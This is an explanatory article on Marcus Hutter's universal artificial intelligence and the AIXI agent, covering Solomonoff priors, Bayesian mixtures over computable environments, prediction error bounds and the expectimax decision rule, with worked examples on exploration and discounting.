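# Universal artificial intelligence and AIXI as an ideal for decision making in unknown environments

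## What is universal artificial intelligence trying to achieve?

Universal artificial intelligence is a mathematical theory of how an agent should act when it knows only that its environment is computable, meaning that a computer program could reproduce its behaviour. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter set out the theory in 2000. It centres on AIXI, an ideal agent that predicts with a weighted average over all computable environments and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI exactly. Hutter offered it as a definition of perfectly intelligent behaviour, to give people who build practical systems something definite to approximate.

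### Agent, environment and reward

The theory treats every situation as an exchange between an agent and its environment. In each cycle, the agent sends an action and the environment returns a percept, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward. Suppose someone has moved to a new city and has to get to work each morning. The action is to take the bus or ride a bike. The observation is whatever the commuter sees on the way, including the clock on arrival, and the reward is a number for how well the morning went, taking into account punctuality, comfort and cost.

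The history is the full sequence of actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. "Take the bus until it has been late twice, then cycle" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin every morning to decide. An environment is a rule that gives a probability for each percept, given the history and the agent's latest action. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes the agent and the environment as two machines that share two tapes. Each machine reads what the other writes and keeps its own working memory hidden. The two roles are symmetrical except for the reward, which Hutter includes for the practical reason that people will eventually be the agent's environment and will want to dictate what counts as good.

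If the agent stands at cycle k and its life ends at cycle m, the value of a policy in an environment is the expected sum

rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ

where r is the reward in each cycle and the expectation runs over all the percepts that the environment might return. The number of cycles in the sum, m − k + 1, is the horizon. Too short a horizon can ruin a policy. Hutter's example is an agent that plays one chess game after another and gets a reward of 1 only when it wins. With a horizon of one move, it has no reason to prefer any move to another until it can give mate at once. Paying it after every move for the pieces on the board would still, he thinks, produce very bad chess.

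Without a fixed last cycle, the sum of rewards may grow without limit, in which case totals cannot be used to compare two policies. The usual remedy is to discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t cycles ahead by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below one. At γ = 0.9, the commuter values a good ride ten days ahead at about a third of one today, and a good ride fifty days ahead at about half of one per cent. Every day still counts towards the sum, but the effective horizon is only about ten days. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) objected that discounting does not really solve the problem because it reintroduces a fixed horizon. He saw some appeal in weights that fall as a power of time, which make the horizon lengthen as the agent ages, because people aged k years do not usually seem to plan much more than k years ahead.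 He was unsure whether the choice of horizon would turn out to be a detail or a central problem.

The commuter's problem is dynamic, because choices come in sequence and affect later options. A monthly bus pass costs money on the first morning and makes every later bus ride cheaper. The problem is also adaptive, because the commuter has to learn by travelling how often the bus is late and which streets flood. These features interact, since a morning on the bicycle gives little information about the bus. A bus ride that looks slightly worse today may be worth taking for what the commuter learns from it. Always taking the best-looking option may mean never finding a better one, but constant experimenting wastes mornings on routes already known to be bad.

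Universal artificial intelligence is a normative theory. It concerns what an agent should do, given its information and what earns it reward, whereas a descriptive theory concerns what people, animals or machines actually do. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) places the theory within the study of acting rationally, separate from cognitive science, which studies how humans think, and behaviourism, which studies how they act. Hutter expects any model of human intelligence to be messy but sees no reason why ideal rational behaviour should be. Because the theory is normative, a survey showing that commuters stick to the bus out of habit would not be evidence against AIXI. Someone disputing a normative theory has to argue that following it would turn out badly or that no agent can follow it.

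### The gap between two older theories

Two theories already covered parts of the commuter's problem. The first, sequential decision theory, gives the best policy when the agent knows the probabilities. Its basic equations come from Richard Bellman's work in the 1950s. A backgammon player, for example, knows the rules and the odds of every throw, and so can in principle calculate the best move.

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction is about predicting data from an unknown process. A forecaster sees a string of bits, knows nothing about the process that produced them, and has to give a probability that the next bit is 1. Solomonoff defined a single universal way of doing this and later proved that its probabilities converge to the true ones whenever the process is computable. But the forecaster only observes, and its predictions don't affect later bits, just as predicting rain doesn't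 change the weather.

*A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter's report of April 2000, founded the field. It addresses the case that neither theory covers, in which an agent has to act in a world whose probabilities it does not know. The shorter paper of December 2000 gives poker, auctions and driving a car as examples. Engineers already had methods for such problems, called reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Hutter judged that these methods worked only where the number of distinct situations was small or someone had found a way to make it small, and that they gave no general answer to how much to experiment. He proposed keeping the decision rule of sequential decision theory and replacing the unknown true probability with a version of Solomonoff's universal probability, extended to take actions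 as inputs.

Joining the theories is difficult because a passive forecaster receives the same data whatever it predicts, whereas an agent sees only the consequences of the actions it takes. Hutter pointed out in December 2000 that the convergence proof covers the history that actually occurs, but the agent chooses by comparing many histories that never will. For example, a commuter who always takes the bus may learn to predict its travel time very well and still be badly wrong about how long cycling would take.

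Hutter wrote in the report that, except in special cases, designers know neither the environment in advance nor the utility function, the numerical measure of what they want. The agent can learn from its rewards what its designers want. This reliance on rewards limits the definition of AIXI to agents that maximise an external reward signal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends the definition to agents with other utility functions. According to the paper, this extension is interesting for decision theory and possibly important for keeping AI systems to human aims.

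Hutter uses the word "solve" in a special sense in his claims about AIXI. He explains that solving a problem "formally" means giving a rigorous mathematical definition that uniquely identifies the solution, even if nobody can compute it.

Whether Solomonoff settled even the passive case is still disputed. Sterkenburg (2026) quotes, in *Solomonoff induction*, the standard textbook's hope that the theory "may give a rigorous and satisfactory solution" to the problem of induction, the question of what justifies inferring the future from the past. He contrasts this with what he calls the Bayesian establishment view, that any such justification depends on one's starting assumptions, so no prior is truly universal. That view also has critics, but if it is right, AIXI is the best response to one particular set of starting assumptions, and "universal" describes the range of hypotheses it considers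 more than the justification for them.

### Programs as a measure of simplicity

Solomonoff and Hutter both used the length of computer programs to compare the simplicity of possible worlds. A program is a finite string of bits that a machine reads as instructions. A universal Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. It has unlimited memory and, given the right program, can simulate any other computing machine. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a chosen universal machine output it.

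Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, uses the example of a string made of 01 written 32 times. It has 64 digits, but a short instruction to repeat "01" thirty-two times produces all of them, and the instruction would be barely longer for thirty-two million repetitions. The string 11010001011010001110010110011100, by contrast, has no evident pattern, and presumably no description of it is much shorter than the string itself. But a string that looks irregular can still have a short description. The digits of π look just as irregular, yet a short program can print as many of them as anyone wants.

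Most strings have no short description. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

K depends on the machine, because an instruction that is short in one programming language may be long in another. But any universal machine can simulate any other using a translation program of fixed length, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant that is the same for every object. This constant hardly matters for long strings, but it can be larger than K itself for strings as short as the two above, so they illustrate the idea only loosely. Another difficulty is that no program can compute K for every string.

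In Hutter's theory, an environment is a program that reads actions and writes percepts. Shorter programs get larger prior weights, which are the probabilities the agent assigns to environments before seeing any evidence. This is the theory's version of Ockham's razor. Hutter combines it with a principle he credits to Epicurus, to keep every explanation that fits the evidence, so the agent still considers complicated environments but gives them small weights.

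### What the theory leaves out, and why

Methods for learning from reward commonly assume that the environment is Markov, meaning that the current state contains everything relevant to what comes next, and stationary, meaning that its rules do not change over time. Hutter makes neither assumption, and he does not assume that the agent can observe the environment's full state. The agent bases its decisions on its entire history, and because that history keeps growing, no situation occurs twice.

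He considers a realistic case in which a typical action and percept together take 2¹⁶ bits, as video images might, and the agent lives for 2³² cycles, about four billion. There are then 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible action–percept pairs, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. The agent cannot try every pair once, let alone wait for an identical case to recur. Any method that relies on repeated trials is therefore useless to it, and it has to generalise from cases that differ.

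The remaining assumptions are that some computable probability distribution generates the percepts and that technical conditions hold, such as bounded rewards. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2005) says that modern physics gives strong evidence that the relevant aspects of the real world meet the first assumption. Most people in the field agree, although the physicist Roger Penrose has suggested that understanding consciousness may require physics that no computer can simulate.

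AIXI's largest omission is the amount of computation it would need. Hutter defends this with a thought experiment. If a programmer had unlimited computing power, perfect chess would be trivial, because the machine could search every line of play to the end, but driving a car or surviving in nature would not be, because nobody has stated exactly what the problem is. On this view, artificial intelligence has to define the problem as well as find a way to compute a solution, and AIXI is a proposed definition. *Universal Artificial Intelligence* likens AIXI to minimax, the exhaustive search of a game tree, which chess programs cannot complete but approximate with heuristics.

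Hutter also argues from the history of science that vague notions such as temperature, infinity and set became far more productive once they were defined exactly. He blames the lack of an agreed definition of intelligence for circular arguments and slow progress. This is a reasonable case for having some formal ideal, but a weaker one for AIXI in particular. The comparison with chess makes AIXI seem a little more objective than it is, because AIXI's best action can depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, unlike the best move in a chess position.

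### From the 2000 report to the present

The first report called the agent AIξ, after the Greek letter xi used for its universal probability, and described it as the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, but the proofs did not establish this. The main claim of the 2003 exposition is "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", and Hutter presents the rest of the work partly as an attempt to make that claim precise. The 2005 book collected the results. Its web page offers 100 to 500 euros for guarantees about AIXI's performance that hold at finite times and not only in the long run, a problem Hutter lists among the core open questions.

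By 2012 Hutter considered the theory of passive prediction essentially complete, but he still wanted stronger results for agents that act. By that time, he and Shane Legg had developed a formal measure of intelligence that AIXI maximises. Joel Veness and colleagues had built a computable approximation of AIXI that learned tic-tac-toe, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) cover two decades of such work in *An Introduction to Universal Artificial Intelligence*, a 500-page textbook for late undergraduates. They describe it as both a prequel and a sequel to the 2005 book because it teaches the prerequisites gently and adds later theory and practical algorithms.

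In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) ask how AI might develop beyond the level of a median human, and they use AIXI as the upper end of their scale. The scale is the Legg–Hutter score, an agent's average performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on simpler ones. A superintelligence, which they define as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything, would score far above a system at the human median, and AIXI has the highest score by construction. Nobody can calculate these scores, and Genewein and colleagues say they do not use the measure literally, but to describe a continuum without fixing exact thresholds. Hutter and Legg are both among the fourteen authors, so the choice of endpoint is not an independent endorsement of AIXI.

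Genewein and colleagues caution against comparing AIXI with a finished language model. AIXI is a learning algorithm, so its proper counterpart is a model's architecture together with its training procedure. They also see some support for current methods in the theory. Training a large model to predict internet text can count as a rough approximation of universal prediction under limited resources, and AIXI's design would suggest adding explicit planning. They acknowledge that these arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and that the theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which does not immediately provide instructions for building an engine.

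AIXI is uncomputable, so it is not among the computable environments it considers and cannot model itself as part of the world it acts in. Average performance across all computable environments may also be the wrong measure for systems that people want to be useful in this world.

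## How does the Bayesian mixture over environments work?

AIXI predicts with a weighted average over all computable environments. After each percept, it uses Bayes' rule to shift weight towards the environments that gave that percept a high probability. Three environments are enough to show the arithmetic.

### An example with three environments

Suppose an agent faces a box with two buttons, Left and Right, and each press gives a reward of 1 or 0. The agent considers three possible environments. In environment 1, Left always gives 1 and Right always gives 0. Environment 2 is the reverse. In environment 3, a fair coin flip determines the reward, whichever button the agent presses. The agent gives these environments prior weights of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

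Let ν stand for any candidate environment and w(ν) for its prior weight. Let a be a sequence of actions and e the sequence of percepts that comes back. Then ν(e‖a) is the probability that ν returns the percepts e if the agent takes the actions a. The mixture is the weighted sum

ξ(e‖a) = Σ w(ν) · ν(e‖a)

over all the candidates. For a first press of Left, the probability of a reward of 1 is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 5/8.

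Suppose that Left pays 0. The mixture gave this result a probability of 3/8. To update, the agent multiplies each weight by the probability its candidate gave this result, then divides each product by 3/8 so that the weights again sum to one. The new weights are the posteriors. The table shows how the weights change over this press and a second one, in which the agent presses Right and receives 1.

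| Environment | Prior weight | After Left pays 0 | After Right then pays 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Left pays 1, Right pays 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| 2: Left pays 0, Right pays 1 | 1/4 | 2/3 | 4/5 |
| 3: a fair coin decides | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/5 |

A single 0 from Left raises the probability that Right gives 1 from 3/8 to 5/6, before the agent has pressed Right. The agent can learn about one button from the other only because environments 1 and 2 link the two buttons' rewards. No result can rule out environment 3, the coin, because a coin can produce any run of results. Instead, its weight relative to environment 2 halves each time environment 2 predicts correctly. If the second press had given 0, environment 2 would have been ruled out and the coin would have had all the weight.

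Each weight in the mixture applies to a whole environment. Suwandi (2026) points out in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* that reapplying the prior weights at every step would generally give a different model. In the example, the mixture gives two zeros in a row from Left a probability of 5/16. Squaring 3/8, the probability of a single zero, would give only 9/64, because that calculation treats the box as if someone might swap it for another between presses.

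If an environment starts with a weight of zero, its weight stays at zero, because each update only multiplies it. A universal prior therefore has to give every candidate environment a positive weight, however small. An agent that starts out certain that no box works by coin flips could watch random payments for a lifetime and still give that explanation zero weight.

### Why the agent's actions are inputs

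The double bar in ν(e‖a) separates the environment's percepts e from the agent's actions a. An environment must be chronological, which means that a percept may depend on earlier actions but not on later ones. Leike and Hutter (2015) stress in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an environment is not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts.

The distinction matters because an agent that treats its own choices as evidence can form false beliefs. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens it. Someone records which box the expert opens and what is inside, then builds a predictive model from the records. It works perfectly as a model of the expert, because if the expert opens box 1, the prize must be in box 1.

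Now the model has to choose for itself. With no information about where the prize is, it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1, and therefore to winning, although the correct probability of winning is still 1/2. The same would happen if it picked box 2.

The error comes from one extra factor in the update. Write θ for the hidden arrangement of the boxes, a for the choice and o for what is inside the chosen box. The two rules make the posterior weight of θ proportional to

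P(θ) · P(a|θ) · P(o|θ,a), if the choice counts as evidence

P(θ) · P(o|θ,a), if the choice is an input

The factor P(a|θ) is the probability of choosing a when the arrangement is θ. It belongs in the calculation when the chooser knows something about θ that the observer does not. An agent's own choice depends only on its history and perhaps a private coin toss, so this factor is the same for every θ and cancels. As Ortega and colleagues put it, an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

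In the button example, suppose the agent treats its own button press as if it came from an expert who knows the environment. This expert always presses the button that pays, except in environment 3, where the expert tosses a coin. Pressing Left would by itself raise the agent's probability of a reward from 5/8 to 9/10, and pressing Right would raise it from 3/8 to 5/6, so the agent would become optimistic about whichever button it pressed.

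The agent can still treat other people's choices as evidence. If it sees a stranger press Left, that press is an observation, and the agent may reasonably suspect that the stranger knows something. How the agent should treat a choice depends on what causes what. If opening a box caused the prize to appear in it, the choice of box would determine where the prize is. AIXI's framework fixes the causal order in advance, because the environment exists from the start and the action is only an input to it.

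Some mixtures predict actions as well as percepts. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) prove in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that, for some perverse sequences of actions, such a mixture never learns an environment that just repeats each action back as the percept.

### The universal list

AIXI's mixture contains every environment that a program can simulate, instead of the three in the example. The programs may use random bits, so the mixture includes environments with chance events.

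The class consists of the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. "Lower semicomputable" means that some program can produce a rising series of numbers that approaches the probability ν(e‖a) from below, but with no bound on the remaining error. Any simulation with random bits meets this condition. One can run it on every possible string of random bits in parallel and add the probability of each string that leads to the percepts e to a running total, which never falls. For sequences without actions, Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, also describe the converse, that each lower semicomputable semimeasure can be generated by some machine fed with coin flips, apart from a technicality about the empty string.

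A semimeasure assigns probabilities to sequences of percepts so that the probabilities of a sequence's one-step continuations can add up to less than the probability of the sequence itself, but never more. Any difference is the probability that nothing follows. For example, suppose a source has a 1/2 chance of never starting, and tosses a fair coin for each bit if it does start. The first bit is 0 with probability 1/4 and 1 with probability 1/4, and there is no first bit with probability 1/2.

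*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* explains that the theory has to accept semimeasures because no algorithm can identify all the programs that stop returning percepts. Such a program may return percepts for a million cycles and then run forever without returning another. Approximating the mixture requires at least being able to list its members, and no algorithm can list all the environments that keep returning percepts without also listing some that stop.

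The mixture inherits these losses. Wood and colleagues prove that Solomonoff's prior, the version without actions, loses some probability after every string. For any program whose output begins with the string x, there is a slightly longer program that runs the first one until it has printed as many bits as x contains, and then stops. Together, the programs that stop account for a share of the probability of x that is at least a constant times 2⁻ᴷ, where K is the complexity of the length of x.

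One way to interpret the missing probability is as the agent's chance of dying. Rewards after death then contribute nothing to value, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. In an example from *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, one action safely gives a reward of 1, while another gives a reward of 2 but carries a 1/2 chance each time that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. With a discount that halves at every step, always playing safe has a value of 1, and always taking the risk has a value of 2/3. Another interpretation is that the missing probability represents complete ignorance about what comes next, because some of the hypotheses have stopped making predictions. The paper's authors know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death.

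A third option is to rescale the probabilities at each step so that they sum to one, keeping their ratios. Leike (2016) shows in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that this normalisation never lowers the probability of any sequence. The choice among these options hardly affects the prediction guarantee below, but it can matter a good deal when the agent compares futures in which it might stop receiving percepts.

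### Weights from program length

AIXI's standard prior gives an environment ν the weight

w(ν) = 2⁻ᴷ⁽ᵛ⁾

where K(ν) is the Kolmogorov complexity of ν. Every additional bit of program length halves the weight. An environment with a ten-bit program gets about one thousandth, and one that needs a hundred bits gets about 8 × 10⁻³¹. The theory uses programs that mark their own end, so that no complete program is the beginning of another, and this guarantees that the weights sum to at most one.

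The mixture's weights depend on the reference machine, and an unlucky choice of machine can make the agent behave very badly. No algorithm can compute the mixture exactly, but one can approximate it from below.

Solomonoff's original construction does without an explicit list. It uses a universal machine that reads its program from one tape and writes its output on another, moving forwards only on both, so that it can never take back a symbol. Fill the program tape with fair coin flips. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output starts with the string x. A particular program p of n bits appears at the start of the tape with probability 2⁻ⁿ, which gives

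M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p)

where the sum runs over programs whose output starts with x. As *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) notes, such a machine may write more when it gets more input. Every extension of a successful program therefore also succeeds, and to avoid double counting the sum includes only the shortest successful beginning of each. For the interactive version, the machine also reads the agent's actions, and the sum runs over programs that answer the actions a with the percepts e.

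This construction favours simplicity without an explicit rule to do so, because coin flips are more likely to produce a particular short program than a particular long one. A string also gets more probability if many different programs produce it, in keeping with the principle Hutter credits to Epicurus.

Wood and colleagues proved in 2011 that weighted sums and random programs define exactly the same set of priors. In their argument, each program for a universal machine begins with a header that names another machine, and the rest is input for that machine. Grouping the programs by header turns M into a weighted sum over machines, where a header of length ℓ contributes a weight of 2^(−ℓ). Conversely, given any admissible set of weights, one can design a universal machine whose headers reproduce them. *A generalized characterization of algorithmic probability* (2015) strengthens the result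 by showing that one can fix the list of semimeasures in advance and still match every random-program prior with suitable weights.

Members of the family need not be equal. For the same universal machine, the random-program prior and the sum with weights 2⁻ᴷ are generally different functions, each at most a constant times the other. Wyeth and Hutter state the same relation for the interactive mixture.

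A constant factor is harmless in the long run but can noticeably change early predictions. With equal weights of 1/3 in the button example, the mixture would stay within a factor of 1.5 of the original for any sequence of presses and payments, but the probability that Left pays 1 on the first press would be 1/2 instead of 5/8. Between two universal machines, the constant can be so large that the differences may last for the agent's entire lifetime.

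### A limit on prediction errors

Let μ be the true environment, and suppose that it is on the list with weight w. The mixture is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is w · μ(e‖a). So for every sequence of actions and percepts,

ξ(e‖a) ≥ w · μ(e‖a)

This property is called dominance. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* states it for Solomonoff's prior, with w equal to 2⁻ᴷ. Dominance limits the total prediction error over all time, and deriving this limit takes three steps.

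Dominance implies that log₂(μ/ξ) is at most log₂(1/w) for every history. The average of log₂(μ/ξ) over histories produced by μ is the relative entropy, which measures in bits how much worse ξ fits the data than the true environment μ does. This average is therefore also at most log₂(1/w), however long the history runs.

Second, the probability of a history is a product of one-step probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. The total relative entropy is therefore a sum of nonnegative terms, one for each step, and each term compares the two predictions of the next percept.

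Third, by a standard inequality, the squared differences between the true and predicted probabilities, summed over all possible percepts, are at most ln 2 times that step's relative entropy. This holds even if the predicted probabilities sum to less than one, because the missing probability can be assigned to an extra outcome, "no further percept", whose true probability is zero.

Putting these together,

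total expected squared error ≤ ln 2 · log₂(1/w)

Solomonoff proved a bound of this kind for bits in 1978, and Hutter's *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* gives it for any finite set of symbols. Suwandi states the version for an agent that acts. The bound in Hutter's 2003 exposition is half as large because it includes the error on only one of two possible symbols.

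For a true environment with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the total is at most about 69, even if the agent lives forever. A single step can contribute as much as 2, when the mixture assigns probability 1 to one percept and the true environment assigns probability 1 to another. A step on which the mixture's probability for some percept is off by more than 0.1 contributes at least 0.01, so the expected number of such steps is below 7,000.

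In the button example, suppose environment 2, which has a weight of 1/4, is the true one and the agent presses Left every time. The squared errors of the first three predictions are 0.78, 0.06 and 0.02. The total over all time is about 0.87, which is below the bound of 1.39.

When the true environment involves no chance, an even simpler argument limits how often the agent can guess wrong. Suppose the agent always guesses the percept that the mixture considers most likely. Whenever the guess is wrong, the actual percept had a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole history falls by at least half. By dominance, that probability can never fall below the true environment's weight w. If w is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the agent can make at most 100 wrong guesses.

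Hutter also compares the number of errors a passive forecaster makes with the number made by one that knows the true probabilities. If the true distribution has a complexity of 100 bits and the forecaster that knows it makes a million errors, a forecaster using the universal mixture makes at most about 17,000 more.

These are strong results for so few assumptions, though 100 bits is a very short description of a world. If the shortest program for the true environment were a megabyte long, the bound would be about 5.5 million. The bound also doesn't restrict when the errors occur, so rare errors can come arbitrarily late. For example, an environment may imitate a simpler one for a billion steps and then change, with much of the error coming after the change. Leike notes that even on a computable sequence, where the total error is finite, the predictions approach certainty more slowly than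 any computable function.

The proof relies only on the mixture's dominance. Wood and colleagues show that some priors dominate the whole class without belonging to Solomonoff's family. For example, a universal prior still dominates after it is altered to give each value of the first bit a probability of exactly 1/2. They leave open whether Solomonoff's smaller family has any advantage for prediction.

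### Predictions for untried actions

The bound holds for an agent that chooses its actions in response to what it sees. The same policy picks the actions whether μ or ξ supplies the percepts, so along any history the action probabilities cancel in the ratio μ/ξ and the proof works as before. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in this proof and adds that this will change when he analyzes rewards.

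The expected error, however, is an average over the histories produced when the agent follows its own policy in the true environment. The sum therefore includes only on-policy predictions, which are about actions the policy takes. Off-policy predictions, which are about actions it does not take, can be wrong forever without violating the bound.

Suppose the example also includes a fourth environment, in which both buttons always pay 0, with the same prior weight as environment 2. If environment 2 is the true one and the agent only ever presses Left, environments 2 and 4 both predict every payment perfectly. Each update therefore multiplies their weights by the same number, so the two weights stay equal, while the weights of the other two environments approach 0. The agent soon predicts the payment from Left almost perfectly, but its probability that Right pays 1 settles at 1/2. The true probability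 is 1, and more presses of Left will not bring the agent's estimate closer to it.

Leike proves that, on the histories the agent's policy generates, the mixture's beliefs about the entire future, not just the next percept, converge to the true ones with probability one. In the passive case, this covers general statements as well as single predictions. If the world never produces a raven that isn't black, the probability Solomonoff's prior assigns to it never doing so approaches one, even though the agent has seen only finitely many ravens at any point.

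The agent therefore learns the value of its own policy. If it keeps pressing Left, its estimate of the reward from Left converges to the true value. But its estimate for a rival policy may stay far too low, and Suwandi gives counterexamples showing that accuracy along the agent's own path cannot control the error for the alternatives. An agent that underestimates Right has a reason to avoid it, and while it avoids Right, it receives none of the percepts that would correct the mistake. The mixture does not make the agent try every action often enough to prevent this. If the agent did, as Leike observes, every action would count as on-policy.

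## How does AIXI turn its predictions into actions?

AIXI goes through every possible future up to its horizon and weights the rewards in each by the probability that the mixture ξ assigns to that future. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will choose its later actions in the same way.

### The equation

Suppose the agent is at cycle k and its last cycle is m. Hutter defines its next action as

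aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] · ξ(e₁…eₘ‖a₁…aₘ)

Here max(a) means trying every action a and keeping the largest result, and Σ(e) means adding up the results for every percept e. The arg max at the front returns the action that gives the largest result. Actions and percepts before cycle k come from the actual history, and those from cycle k onward are hypothetical.

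The calculation starts at the right-hand end of the formula with a single future, which specifies an action and a percept for every cycle from k to m. The agent adds up the rewards in that future and multiplies the total by the probability that the mixture gives to those percepts if the agent takes those actions. Strictly, this should be the probability given the history so far, but that would only divide every term by the same number, so Hutter leaves the division out.

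Next, Σ(eₘ) adds these products over all the percepts that could arrive in the last cycle, which gives an average for each possible last action, and max(aₘ) keeps the highest average. This determines what the agent would do in cycle m after any possible history. The agent then does the same for cycle m − 1, using the results for cycle m, and works back to the present. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax. It resembles the minimax search used in chess programs, but it averages over percepts instead of assuming that an opponent makes the best reply.

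The maxima and sums must alternate in order of time so that each action can depend on earlier percepts but not on later ones.

### A safe action and a risky one

Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of 0.6. A risky action gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, and the agent assigns each possibility a probability of 1/2. With one cycle left, the risky action has an expected reward of 0.5, so the agent chooses the safe action.

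With two cycles left, the agent first works out what it would do in the last one. If the risky action has just paid 1, the agent is certain that it will pay again, and repeats it for 1. If it has just paid 0, the agent takes the safe action for 0.6. If the agent has just played safe, it has learned nothing about the risky action, and plays safe again for 0.6. The two possible first actions are therefore worth

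risky first: ½ × (1 + 1) + ½ × (0 + 0.6) = 1.3

safe first: 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The agent tries the risky action, although it expects 0.1 less reward from it in the first cycle. Seeing the result raises the expected reward in the second cycle from 0.6 to 0.8, which more than makes up for the loss. The agent explores because the equation allows the second action to depend on the first percept. The equation contains no bonus for curiosity or instruction to experiment.

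Changing the order changes the value. If the agent had to fix both actions in advance, it would do best to play safe twice for 1.2, and trying the risky action would be pointless. If it could see all the percepts before choosing, it would expect ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.6. The correct value of 1.3 lies between these because the agent can find out which kind of risky action it faces, but only by taking it.

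| Cycles left | Value of risky now | Value of safe now, then the best continuation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 7.5 |

A longer horizon makes the trial more valuable, since the agent can use what it learns for longer. With n cycles left, the trial is worthwhile if the agent assigns a probability above 3/(2n + 3) to the risky action giving more reward than the safe one. This threshold is 0.6 with one cycle left, about 0.43 with two and 0.13 with ten. An agent that starts below its threshold takes the safe action and learns nothing. The threshold then rises as fewer cycles remain, so the agent never tries the risky action. AIXI explores only when its prior and horizon make a trial look worthwhile, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* notes that it may never come to act optimally if its universal prior is badly chosen.

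Hutter compares AIXI with the traditional Bayesian treatment of bandit problems, in which a gambler faces several slot machines that each pay out with a fixed but unknown probability. The gambler starts with a uniform prior over each probability and maximises the expected total payout over all remaining plays. This sometimes means playing a machine that has a poor record but that the gambler has hardly tried. AIXI replaces the unknown payout probabilities with unknown computable environments, and the uniform prior with one that favours short programs. Many practical learning programs instead take a random action occasionally, and their designers have to decide how often.

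### Discounting and the effective horizon

Let γₜ be the discount weight on a reward in cycle t, and Γₜ the total weight from cycle t onwards, γₜ + γₜ₊₁ + … . *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) gives the value of taking action a in cycle t, in an environment ν, as

(1/Γₜ) Σ(e) ν(e | history, a) · [γₜ · r + Γₜ₊₁ · V]

where r is the reward in the percept e and V is the value of continuing from the next cycle. For AIXI, the mixture ξ takes the place of ν and V is the value of the best continuation. Dividing by Γₜ keeps values on the same scale as a single reward, so if every reward lies between 0 and 1, every value does too.

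The effective horizon is the number of cycles that carry all but a chosen small share of the remaining weight. With geometric discounting at γ = 0.9, the first 10 cycles carry about 65 per cent of the weight and the first 44 carry 99 per cent. At γ = 0.99, it takes 459 cycles to reach 99 per cent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, those after the 99 per cent point contribute at most 0.01 to the value, so an agent that ignores them when planning loses at most that much.

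The discount rate also affects how willing the agent is to explore. Suppose the safe and risky actions remain available forever. On the scale of a single reward, playing safe forever is worth 0.6, and trying the risky action first is worth 0.5 + 0.3γ, which is higher only if γ is above 1/3. At γ = 0.3 the trial is worth 0.59, so even an agent that lives forever never finds out whether the risky action is better.

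Leaving out discounting causes a different problem. Hutter imagines an agent that earns s² days of holiday by working s days in a row. Each day of holiday gives a reward of 1 and each working day gives 0. If the agent lives for 110 days, its best plan is to work for 10 days and then take 100 off. Alternating two days of work with four days of holiday would give it only about 73. The longer it lives, the longer it should work first, and if it lives forever, it can always do better by working one more day. It therefore works forever and never gets any reward. This happens even to an agent that knows the environment exactly, so better predictions would not help.

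### One plan for life, or a new plan at every step

The equation describes an agent that makes a new plan in every cycle. A different agent could choose a complete policy at the start and follow it throughout. In the two-cycle example, there are six such policies, since the second action may depend on the first percept. The best policy is to try the risky action, then repeat it if it gives a reward and otherwise take the safe action. This policy has a value of 1.3. The agent that replans takes the same actions.

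Hutter states that, for a fixed lifetime, choosing among whole policies gives the same actions as running the expectimax calculation cycle by cycle. Suppose that after some history, an agent that recalculates each cycle found a better continuation than the one in its original plan. Substituting that continuation would have raised the original plan's expected reward at the start, so the original plan cannot have been the best. Updating on the history doesn't change which continuation is best, because Bayes' rule scales up the probabilities of all the remaining possible futures by the same factor, and rewards already received are the same for every continuation. The two methods can choose different actions only after histories that had zero probability under the original plan, or if they break ties differently.

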